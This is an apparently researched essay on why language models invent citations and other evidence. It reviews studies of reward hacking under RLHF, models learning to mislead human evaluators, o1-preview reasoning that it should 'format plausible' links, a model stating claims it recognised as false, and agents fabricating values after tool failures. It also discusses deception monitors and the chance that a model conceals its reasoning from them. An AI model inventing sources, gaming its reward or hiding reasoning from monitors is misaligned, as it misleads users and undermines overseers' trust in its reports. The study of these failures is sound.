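In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and train a "reward model" to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers it scores highly. If the evaluators never checked the references, the language model can raise its score by citing more sources, real or not. This would be reward hacking, since its answers would only appear better sourced.

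*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a related argument about tests with right-or-wrong grading. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly can expect 0.1 points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors. Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to train models that guess. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

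This second argument applies less directly to references. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but an invented title will almost never match a real paper, so a grader who looked it up would nearly always mark it wrong. Right-or-wrong grading could still teach a general habit of answering that carries over to requests for sources. The paper supports its argument with mathematics and a review of benchmarks, not with experiments that train models under different scoring rules.

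### Following the same models through training

Naboulsi tested the incentive account on three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. For each model, the study used four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training): the base model, the model after it had learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the model after optimisation on preferences, and the final release. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

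The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, such as academic papers with at least 1,000 citations, and a third about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The other 300 had no correct citation, because Naboulsi had made up their subjects and searched several databases to make sure nothing similar existed.

Every checkpoint answered each question under four conditions. One prompt contained only the question. The second added a request for at least two academic citations, and the third added a statement that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. The table combines the 43,200 answers from all four conditions.

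| Model | Share of answers with | Base | After imitation | After preference optimisation | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Any citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| | An invented citation | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| | An invented citation | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Any citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| | An invented citation | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

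For each model, the share of answers with citations and the share with an invented citation rise together. Dividing the second by the first shows that a little over 60% of OLMo 2's answers with citations included an invented one at every stage. For the larger Llama model, it stayed between about 43% and 49%. Only the smaller Llama model got clearly worse, from 44% to 66%, partly because its final version put more citations into each answer that had any. The base figures are less certain because OLMo 2's base version cited something in only about 190 of its 3,600 answers.

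Together with Chen and colleagues' comparison of the two versions of Qwen3-30B, this suggests that post-training changes how often a model offers a reference much more than it changes which references the model can recall.

### What a request for citations does

When the prompt contained only the question, the post-trained checkpoints invented a citation in an estimated 34.2% of answers. Adding a request for citations raised that rate to 73.7%, but in the three base models it lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. Each model's weights were the same under both prompts, so the request caused the change. The pattern held in law, medicine and academic research. The rates are rough, because the AI judge that assessed most of the citations sometimes classified real ones as fabricated.

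When the prompt asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, probably because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. The fall in the base models therefore doesn't mean they were being careful.

Answer length alone doesn't explain the effect of asking for citations. The request might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for references. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs controlled for this. Invented citations appeared in about 45% of the post-trained models' answers to that prompt, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. The gap was 12.6 points under the checking procedure that Naboulsi had registered, which let more invented citations pass as real.

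The number of citations explains more of the difference between post-trained and base models. An answer failed if it contained even one invented citation, so a model that cites more will fail more often even if each citation is just as reliable. Answers contained 1.48 citations on average when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked for length. In a later analysis with three more checkpoints, Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations. The difference between how post-trained and base models responded to the request for citations then shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

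The effect also depended on the question. This table shows the share of answers with an invented citation across all twelve checkpoints, nine of which are post-trained.

| Subject of the question | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty preferred | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure work | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| No correct citation | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

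The request for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where missing knowledge should matter least. This is probably because the prompt required at least two citations. A model might recall the famous paper in the question and then invent a second reference to meet the minimum. In law, the rate tripled from 18% to 54%, perhaps because the prompt specified *academic* citations for answers about court cases.

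For questions with no correct citation, asking for a long answer led to more invented sources than asking for citations did. Naboulsi's statistical model ranks the two requests in the same order for the post-trained checkpoints alone. The 28.4-point gap therefore averages quite different results and comes entirely from questions about real works.

### Evidence against the reward explanation

During post-training, the rate of invention rose about as steeply for questions about obscure works as for those about well-known ones, with an odds ratio of 1.09 per training stage (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it.

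With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The three extra checkpoints raised this to 83%, and the odds ratio then dropped to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. This is fairly good evidence against the specific prediction but weaker evidence against the incentive account in general, because an evaluator who never checks references would reward invented ones on every subject.

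The missing-knowledge account predicts that models treat an obscure work much like one that doesn't exist, and this prediction also failed. When the prompt contained only the question, models invented citations in 29% of answers about obscure works and 55% of answers where no correct citation existed. But this difference is weak evidence about incentives, because models can recall some obscure works, whereas any citation they give when no correct one exists must be wrong.

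The timing is a bigger problem for the incentive account, because between 60% and 68% of each model's total rise came at the imitation stage, when the model receives no reward for pleasing an evaluator. The example answers could still pass on the effects of an earlier reward if they came from models that had already had preference training. Preference optimisation then added another 12 to 16 percentage points, while the share of answers with any citation rose by roughly 20 points. The last stage added almost nothing.

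One of the extra checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model. It invented citations in 47.8% of answers when given only the question and in 71.7% when the prompt also asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Its pre-training data may have included many examples of an assistant answering questions, in which case "base" would be a misleading label. With the new checkpoints included, the rate for post-trained models still rose when the prompt asked for citations, from 35.2% to 74.9%, but the rate did not fall for all four base models.

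All these models date from 2024 and have between 8 and 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi didn't test any of the leading commercial models, whose post-training may have had different effects. Claude Opus 4.8's frequent refusals, for example, show that post-training doesn't always produce a model that fills in whatever the user asks for.

### Whether evaluators reward more citations

The incentive account also requires that evaluators, or the reward models trained on their choices, favour answers with more citations. Naboulsi built a simple scorer to see what such a preference would do. It rated answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked, without checking whether the sources existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Llama checkpoints and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from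 the final release.

The scorer preferred the final release's answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so the preference came almost entirely from the final release citing more. That comparison can't show whether plausible-looking details matter too, because 856 of its 904 pairs were ties, probably between answers with no citations. The scorer also seems to have learned from the difference between base and post-trained answers rather than from human choices. These results show that a reward for citing more would favour the post-trained models, but not that developers used such a reward.

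Evidence from real users gives the incentive account more support. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people put questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. Across about 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. An AI model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. This is only a correlation, so users may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

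Experts who could open the sources slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. An answer that drew on more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen.

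Hou and colleagues also had four AI models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. Two showed no clear preference about the number of citations, and the other two preferred fewer. The strongest effect, a drop of 12.8 points, came from Skywork, the only one of the four trained as a reward model. A reward model therefore doesn't necessarily favour answers with more citations.

Nearly all the citations in these two studies came from systems that had searched for documents, so the results don't show how evaluators respond to invented ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a paper on AI models as judges, cites earlier work in which fake references swayed both human and AI judges. The incentive to invent sources probably exists when evaluators are casual users, and is weaker or absent when they know the subject and can read the sources. Developers mostly haven't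 disclosed which kind of evaluator had more influence on a given commercial model.

### Following instructions or hacking the reward

Naboulsi considers reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation, because instruction-following could also explain the results. A model that has learned to comply with requests, but has no way to look anything up, will answer a request for two citations with whatever it can produce. It could do this even if no evaluator had ever rewarded an invented reference. The length control doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it rules out only long answers as the cause.

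Invented sources also became much rarer when the prompt included a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Both explanations predict this, because the statement is an instruction as well as a hint about what an evaluator would prefer.

The explanations overlap because models learn to follow instructions partly from evaluators' ratings. If evaluators rewarded responses that gave two invented references when a user asked for two, the model learned to invent references from those ratings. If they rewarded compliance only on other tasks, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, the model invents references as a side effect of learning to follow instructions, which is generally useful.

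To separate the two, researchers would have to change only the reward during training. They could start with three copies of a model that had learned from example answers containing no invented references. The first copy would earn rewards for following instructions on tasks that never involve sources. The second would do the same tasks but also earn rewards for answers that look well sourced to an evaluator who doesn't check. The third would do the same tasks as the second, but its evaluator would look up every citation and penalise the invented ones.

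If the first copy, trained only to follow instructions, invented as many sources as the second, which was also rewarded without source checks, instruction-following would be enough to explain the behaviour. If the second invented many more, the unchecked reward would be a cause. The third copy, penalised for invented sources, would show how much checking helps. But a low rate there wouldn't explain why ordinary models invent sources, because a penalty can suppress the behaviour whatever its cause.

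### An experiment that did change the reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared different rewards, but they studied reading comprehension and programming, not references. In the reading task, a small model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers first trained it to imitate example arguments and then applied RLHF. Thirty-five people, who could see the text, had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right.

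After RLHF, people accepted more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the reward model was based on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, people accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. On programming tasks, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

As in Naboulsi's study, the model already invented evidence after the imitation stage. It still did so after RLHF, and people found the later inventions more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations, including figures for the benefit to the British and US economies. An evaluator accepted the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". RLHF seems to have made the inventions more effective, but Wen and colleagues don't report whether they became more frequent.

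They also trained a version that was rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward made the model more misleading. Part of the difference in the reading task, though, arose because the correctness reward did nothing to improve the model's arguments, so people often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure".

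A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much the study shows about normal training. They found that the reward model was never given the text that the questions were about, so it could not check whether answers were correct. The training software also cut the text so short that the language model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and so could not learn to answer them correctly.

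When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the two problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. They reran only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators, so they don't know whether the newer model's arguments would have misled people.

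Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that hiding the text from the reward model was realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long document either. This is a poor defence of the study as a test of standard RLHF, because a competent developer would normally show the reward model the text. But the argument does apply to a chatbot without web search that cites papers to someone who won't look them up. Even in that case, the critics' last experiment suggests that an unchecked reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. The critics measured reward and accuracy, however, and a model could invent many more quotations without changing its accuracy.

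## Is inventing a source dishonest, or only mistaken?

An invented source misleads the reader about what evidence exists, whatever happened inside the model. Calling it a lie also requires showing that the model took the source to be fake, and nobody has shown this for references. Calling it an "honest mistake" requires evidence too, because the phrase implies that the model took the source to be real. In most cases, it is accurate to say that the model misrepresented its evidence by presenting a guess as a known source.

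Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Researchers mostly set that question aside and look for something that functions like a belief. They examine how a model answers questions about a reference it gave, what it writes while reasoning, and what its internal activity encodes.

### Asking a model about its own references

Detectives are taught to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who really saw an event should agree on the details. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried the same technique on six models from OpenAI and Meta in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked each model for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics and searched the web for every title. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and the worst model, Llama 2 13B, invented 76.7%.

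The researchers then asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session listed four authors and another listed three, with no name in common. They also asked directly whether each work existed, ten times per wording. For GPT-4, agreement between the author lists separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878 (0.5 is chance). The best direct question scored 0.887. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but neither worked well on the smallest Llama model.

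Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can, in this sense, be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference, but the sense is limited. Giving three different author lists shows that the model has no stable memory of who wrote the work, but it may also fail to recall who wrote a real paper. GPT-4's answers when asked directly whether a paper exists are closer to a belief, since it said yes less often about titles it had invented. But it gave those answers later, to a different question, and may not have judged whether the paper existed when it wrote the title.

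The technique also failed when GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. If any invented reference is an honest mistake, it is probably one like this, where the model consistently answers as if the book were real.

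### What o1 wrote before it answered

Some models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can provide evidence from the moment the model produced the reference. OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, for its reasoning model o1-preview. The company had another model, GPT-4o, check o1-preview's reasoning and answers for 102,443 artificial prompts for deception.

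GPT-4o flagged 811 answers (0.79%). OpenAI classified 389 of them, or 0.38% of all answers, as "intentional hallucinations", meaning the reasoning contained some evidence that the answering model was aware its answer was incorrect. Most were responses to requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model could not look up.

The true number could be much lower. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set of deceptive and non-deceptive answers, but deceptive answers were rare in the main test. If the monitor wrongly flagged just one ordinary answer in 300 there, it would produce about 340 false alarms. OpenAI attributed 221 of the 811 flagged answers to fairly harmless causes, such as truncation.

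But 0.38% is a share of all answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts asked for references. The rate among those prompts was almost certainly higher.

In the example OpenAI published, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. In its reasoning, o1-preview wrote that it should give "actual or plausible links", and then that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It replied "Sure" and listed a recipe from the site Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link, followed by eleven more references. According to OpenAI, none of them exist.

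This reasoning doesn't show that the model believed the links were fake, and the excerpt contains no judgement that the page did not exist. A model can remember a web address without being able to open it, just as it can remember a paper's title. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with brownie recipes, so a link to one of them was a reasonable guess.

The example does show that o1-preview treated real and merely plausible links as equally acceptable, and didn't tell the user which kind it was giving. Someone who asks for references wants real ones, and o1-preview would very probably have said so if asked. The example is therefore good evidence that the model passed off guesses as references, but weak evidence that it lied about whether they existed.

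OpenAI also calls it an open research question whether a chain of thought accurately reflects what produces the answer. The model may already have been set to produce a list of links and have written reasoning to match. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview tried to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. This finding fits the instruction-following account of fabrication at least as well as the deception account.

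In December, OpenAI (2024) reported results from the same test on the finished version of o1. Intentional hallucinations fell from 389 to 43, or 0.04% of answers, and again came mostly from requests for references. The newer model may have knowingly invented fewer references, but it may also have written less about what it was doing, leaving less for the monitor to detect.

One of the 43 was a list of papers that began with a 2018 article on X-ray optics by "Souza" and "Santos", which OpenAI could not find in a brief search. The company says o1's reasoning suggests that the model knew it could not find references. The published excerpt omits that part of the reasoning, so readers can't judge whether it shows more than the brownie example does.

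### What probes can detect

If a model internally represents an invented citation as a falsehood, a probe that detects falsehoods should respond to it. Naboulsi tested this on the final release of the smaller Llama 3.1 model, using a probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements from two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The probe distinguished true from false very well on other statements of that kind, with an AUC of 0.947.

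The probe failed on citations. It scored 0.434 on 4,587 citations that the model had written, about half of them invented. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so this result is no different from guessing. The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure, since no layer of the model gave a score above 0.528.

A second probe, trained on the citations themselves, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. When Naboulsi used a measure of question difficulty to predict which citations were invented, the score was only 0.522, so the probe wasn't simply detecting hard questions.

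The model's activity therefore differs between invented and real citations, but not in the way it differs between false and true statements. This is slight evidence against the idea that the model represents an invented citation as false. The evidence is only slight because a citation is a very different kind of text from a sentence such as "the Earth orbits the Sun", and a probe may fail to transfer for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues' field-specific probes failed to transfer even between parts of the same reference.

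As Naboulsi says, the successful probe also does not show that the model knows which citations are fake. The probe may be responding to familiarity, since the training data will have included many of the real titles and none of the invented ones. A person can find a name unfamiliar without concluding that nobody has it. The experiment also used a compressed copy of one small model, because Naboulsi could not afford to run the larger one in the original plan.

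### Clearer cases from 2026

Developers of newer models have published stronger evidence of models producing content they register as false, though none of it concerns references. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports a test conversation in which the model received only a placeholder instead of an image. The model still described the image in detail and gave no sign of a problem.

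Anthropic's researchers then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. While the model was describing the image, these descriptions repeatedly referred to fabrication. If they are accurate, the model internally represented that it was making things up as it did so, which the evidence on fabricated references does not show.

However, the tool is itself a language model that can hallucinate, and Anthropic warns against treating its descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. At most, the descriptions show that the model associated its situation with the idea of fabrication. The model can also tell from its input whether the prompt contains an image, but not whether a paper exists, so this case is easier than that of a reference.

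Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a more straightforward case. In a test called MASK, evaluators establish a model's stated beliefs and then pressure it to contradict them. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but went along partly because it considered the answer "low-harm".

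This is assertion against belief, as far as anyone can establish that for a language model. One could object that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory is playing a role. The result does show that current models can state what they recognise as false, so we can't rule out lying about references by arguing that models are incapable of it. But Mythos 5.1 knew the facts about the moon landing, whereas a model usually invents a reference because it can't recall a real one, and it may then have no view about whether the one it wrote exists.

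### Honest error and lying

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* sets out a precise way to separate honest error from lying. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time, in a situation that calls for faithful reporting. In symbols, there is a bug if

F(x) = 1 and, for some claim p, S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p).

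F(x) is 1 when situation x calls for faithful reporting, which excludes games of bluff, for example. S(j, p) is 1 if the model's judgement j affirms claim p and 0 if j denies p. S(y, p) is defined the same way for the model's output y.

A model that presents a reference without a warning affirms that the reference is real. If the model also judged it to be real, there is no bug under Xiao and colleagues' definition, even if the reference is fake. They give this case as an example of what their definition excludes. If the model judged the reference to be fake, there is a bug. If the evidence doesn't show what the model judged, the verdict is "inconclusive".

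Under their strict rules, only the original reasoning counts as direct evidence, and only if we assume that it represents the model's judgement. A later answer, like those that Agrawal and colleagues collected, counts only if the tester can show that it reflects what the model judged when it made the claim. By this standard, we can't tell whether nearly any invented reference on record was dishonest or mistaken. The brownie links are also inconclusive, because the published reasoning contains no judgement about whether they exist.

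Anthropic uses a looser standard in one of its tests. It asks a model whether a made-up thing exists, then asks how people usually apply it. Anthropic considers the model dishonest if it says the thing doesn't exist but answers the second question as if it did, because the model is accepting something it knows to be false.

A model that cites a paper and then denies that it exists when asked directly would fail the same test. But failing doesn't prove that the model lied, because the direct question may prompt a check that it didn't make the first time. People also write things that they would correct if asked, and that is usually careless rather than dishonest.

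### Bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of speech that is neither lying nor honest error. He argued that liars pay attention to the truth because they are trying to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), arguing that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, and that it has no concern for truth.

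"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it has anything like intentions.

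The soft version fits the brownie example well, since "actual or plausible" is close to a statement of indifference. It also requires no belief about whether the links are real, which is an advantage because the evidence suggests that models often have no settled view.

But "bullshit" is too sweeping a description of every answer from a language model, and it describes particular answers better than the models themselves. If the way a model generates text makes the result bullshit, then a correct reference to a famous paper is bullshit too, and the word no longer identifies what is wrong with an invented one. The refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest that models respond to whether they have a reference to give. Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid inventing sources and to decline when it isn't confident. This training evidently doesn't always work, but a model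 that declines when it lacks an answer is not simply indifferent to the truth.

### Misrepresenting the evidence

Suppose a doctor knows that giving aspirin soon after a heart attack saves lives, can't remember the trial that showed it, and makes one up for a footnote. The medical claim is true and the doctor believes it, so the doctor is dishonest only about the evidence.

Now suppose the doctor half remembers a title, has no idea whether it is right, and writes it down as a definite reference. The doctor doesn't believe the paper is fake, so isn't lying about whether it exists. But the footnote falsely implies that the doctor has a reliable basis for citing it. Many invented references from language models seem to be like this. The model combines fragments of real references with plausible details and presents the result as a known work.

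How readers understand a reference depends on the text around it. One GPT-3.5 response included a warning that its bibliography entries were only samples. o1-preview's response could have included a similar warning that the model couldn't look up the links and that some might not work.

One objection is that a model without web search has not consulted any source, so by this argument even a correct reference from memory might seem to misrepresent its basis. But a memorised reference appeared in the model's training data, probably many times, and this is a real but fallible basis for saying that the work exists. The correct reference may still give the false impression that the model has just read the paper, but a reader can find the paper and correct that impression.

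Another objection is that misrepresentation is dishonest only if there is some intention behind it. A faulty fuel gauge misrepresents how much petrol is in the tank, and nobody calls it dishonest. This is a fair point about blame. Saying that an answer misrepresents its evidence describes a flaw in the answer but leaves open whether the model is at fault in the way a person would be. Even so, "factual error" doesn't fully describe the flaw, because the answer would misrepresent its evidence even if everything it said about aspirin were true.

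The definition Xiao and colleagues propose would miss most of these cases. They deliberately leave out implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence so that testers can apply the definition consistently. A reference given without a warning only implies that it has a good basis.

### How research misconduct rules treat invented citations

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and they exclude honest error. A finding of misconduct requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). The definitions of fabrication and falsification are mainly about data and results, so it isn't obvious that they cover citing a made-up paper in the background section of an article.

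Bienz and colleagues argue that inserting invented references unchecked is "indistinguishable from falsification", which the professional societies IEEE and ACM both treat as misconduct. Readers use citations to verify how new work builds on old, they argue, and an invented source prevents this. Their check of the proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing found no untraceable citations in 2021 but 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers.

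The argument is convincing about the harm, because a reader who follows the reference finds nothing whether the author invented it or merely failed to check it. But under misconduct rules, the author's state of mind also matters, and it differs between the two cases. Bienz and colleagues acknowledge that an author may have copied an invented reference from a trusted source such as Google Scholar. That could well be an honest error, while deliberately inventing the reference would not be.

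Many cases between dishonesty and honest mistake are reckless. An author who knows that chatbots invent references, but pastes in a list without looking any of them up, is ignoring a known risk. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers acknowledged using it to produce citations. This doesn't prove that the authors hid anything, because nobody can confirm that AI produced the citations. Resnik and Hosseini also argue that AI-invented citations may be misconduct. The argument is probably strongest for a systematic review, where the cited papers are the data.

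These rules apply to the people who publish a paper, and an author can be reckless in using a reference that the model produced by honest error. But the rules show that people have long recognised a fault between lying and honest error, which someone can commit without believing that the source is fake. Similarly, under Judge Castel's test in *Mata*, a lawyer who deliberately avoids learning the truth can be in bad faith. The nearest parallel in a model is o1-preview, which noted in its reasoning that it couldn't look up the brownie links and then supplied them without a warning.

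### Is an invented source different from any other wrong answer?

There is a good case that inventing a source is only a mistake. A model produces an invented title in the same way as a wrong birthday, often because it can't recall the right answer. Both errors also misrepresent what the model knows, since stating a birthday without qualification implies some basis for it. Anthropic groups a fabricated citation with a wrong date as "a knowledge-calibration problem", meaning a mismatch between the model's confidence and its knowledge.

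Some errors are both factual mistakes and invented sources. The three chatbots that gave wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation each got a fact about Kalai wrong and named a work that doesn't exist. It would be odd to call the same answer an innocent mistake about Kalai and a dishonest one about his dissertation.

Readers can discount an unsupported claim because they know it rests only on the model's word. An invented citation makes the claim look supported, so readers don't know that they still have only the model's word for it.

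Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot's unsupported claims are right 70% of the time, and its claims backed by a real and relevant paper are right 95% of the time. If half of its citations are invented, and the claims attached to them are also right 70% of the time, then its cited claims are right 82.5% of the time overall. A reader who trusts them all at 95% is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. The invented citations cause this overconfidence without making any claim less accurate, so a test that scored only the claims would not detect the harm.

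An invented source also prevents the check it seems to offer. A reader who doubts the claim and looks for the cited paper finds nothing, and still doesn't know whether the claim is false or the paper is just hard to find. With a wrong birthday, by contrast, the reader can look up the right one.

This reply works best when the source is meant to support a claim. The model could have made the claim without it, so inventing the source added only false support. When the user asks only for a list of references, the references are the answer, and inventing one is closer to guessing a birthday. Most of the evidence about what models register, including the tests by Agrawal and colleagues and the brownie example, comes from requests of this kind.

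The two sides are mostly answering different questions. There is little evidence so far that invented sources have a different cause from other errors. But they do a distinct kind of harm, which is enough to make them a distinct failure of honesty in the answer, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

### Which conclusions need a belief

| Conclusion | What has to be true of the model | Evidence for invented references |
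|---|---|---|
| The answer misled the reader about what evidence exists | Nothing beyond the answer itself | Strong, once a search shows that the source doesn't exist |
| The model presented a guess as a known source | It had no reliable basis for the reference and gave no warning | Good: inconsistent author lists and o1-preview's reasoning |
| The model was indifferent to whether the source exists | It would have given the reference either way | Mixed: fits the brownie example, but some models often decline |
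| The model made an honest mistake | It took the source to be real | Plausible for near-copies of real works, otherwise thin |
| The model lied | It took the source to be fake and presented it as real | None that is conclusive |

Only the last two conclusions depend on what the model believed about the source. A lack of proof that the model lied doesn't establish that it made an honest mistake, because a model with no belief either way has done neither in this sense. Most audits of references record only the model's answers, so they can show that readers were misled but not whether the model lied or made an honest mistake.

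## Do AI agents invent other kinds of evidence?

AI agents sometimes report values that no tool returned, data from empty files and results of simulations they never ran. These cases can be easier to prove than an invented reference, because a log of the agent's commands and their results often shows what it did. In some cases the agent had clear evidence that the work had not been done, which strengthens the charge of dishonesty. But many false reports begin with a fault that the agent probably didn't notice.

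### When the only tool fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when the only tool that could answer a question returns nothing usable. Each of their 1,024 questions asked for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest blood result, so the model couldn't know the answer from training. The software forced the model to call the tool, then returned the same useless result however often the model retried.

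The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer with what the tool had returned and labelled the answer dishonest if it gave a value without any warning, or declined for a made-up reason such as a privacy policy. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that fell within the tool's described purpose. When the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of the answers were labelled dishonest, nearly all because they gave a value without a warning. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.2%.

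The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported an error. The tool's status was "error" in the first two rows of the table and "ok" in the others.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
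| Data without the field needed | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

These figures probably overstate how often the model made up a value, because Sethi and colleagues also count repeating a corrupted value as fabrication. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" as a bank balance, the model might invent a balance of $4,182.30, or it might reply that the balance is "#Zx!!", which would mislead hardly anyone. Sethi and colleagues don't report the two kinds of answer separately. Many of the dishonest answers about redacted values may have only repeated the word "[REDACTED]".

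The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt, requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before answering. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%; 92 answers improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without naming a failure state, reduced the share only to 6.5%.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. This is plausible and fits Naboulsi's finding that models invented far fewer citations when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. However, the new instruction also listed the results that count as failures, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, so some of the improvement may come from the list. Because every tool call in the test failed, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done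 perfectly, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

The instruction also helped less when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three toolkits for building agents. Dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. None of the nine toolkits they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

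### When the agent can try another way

When a tool fails, real agents can often look for the answer elsewhere. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server. They made one tool fail in each run, but always left another route to the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones.

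In 17.3% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for the smaller of two Llama models.

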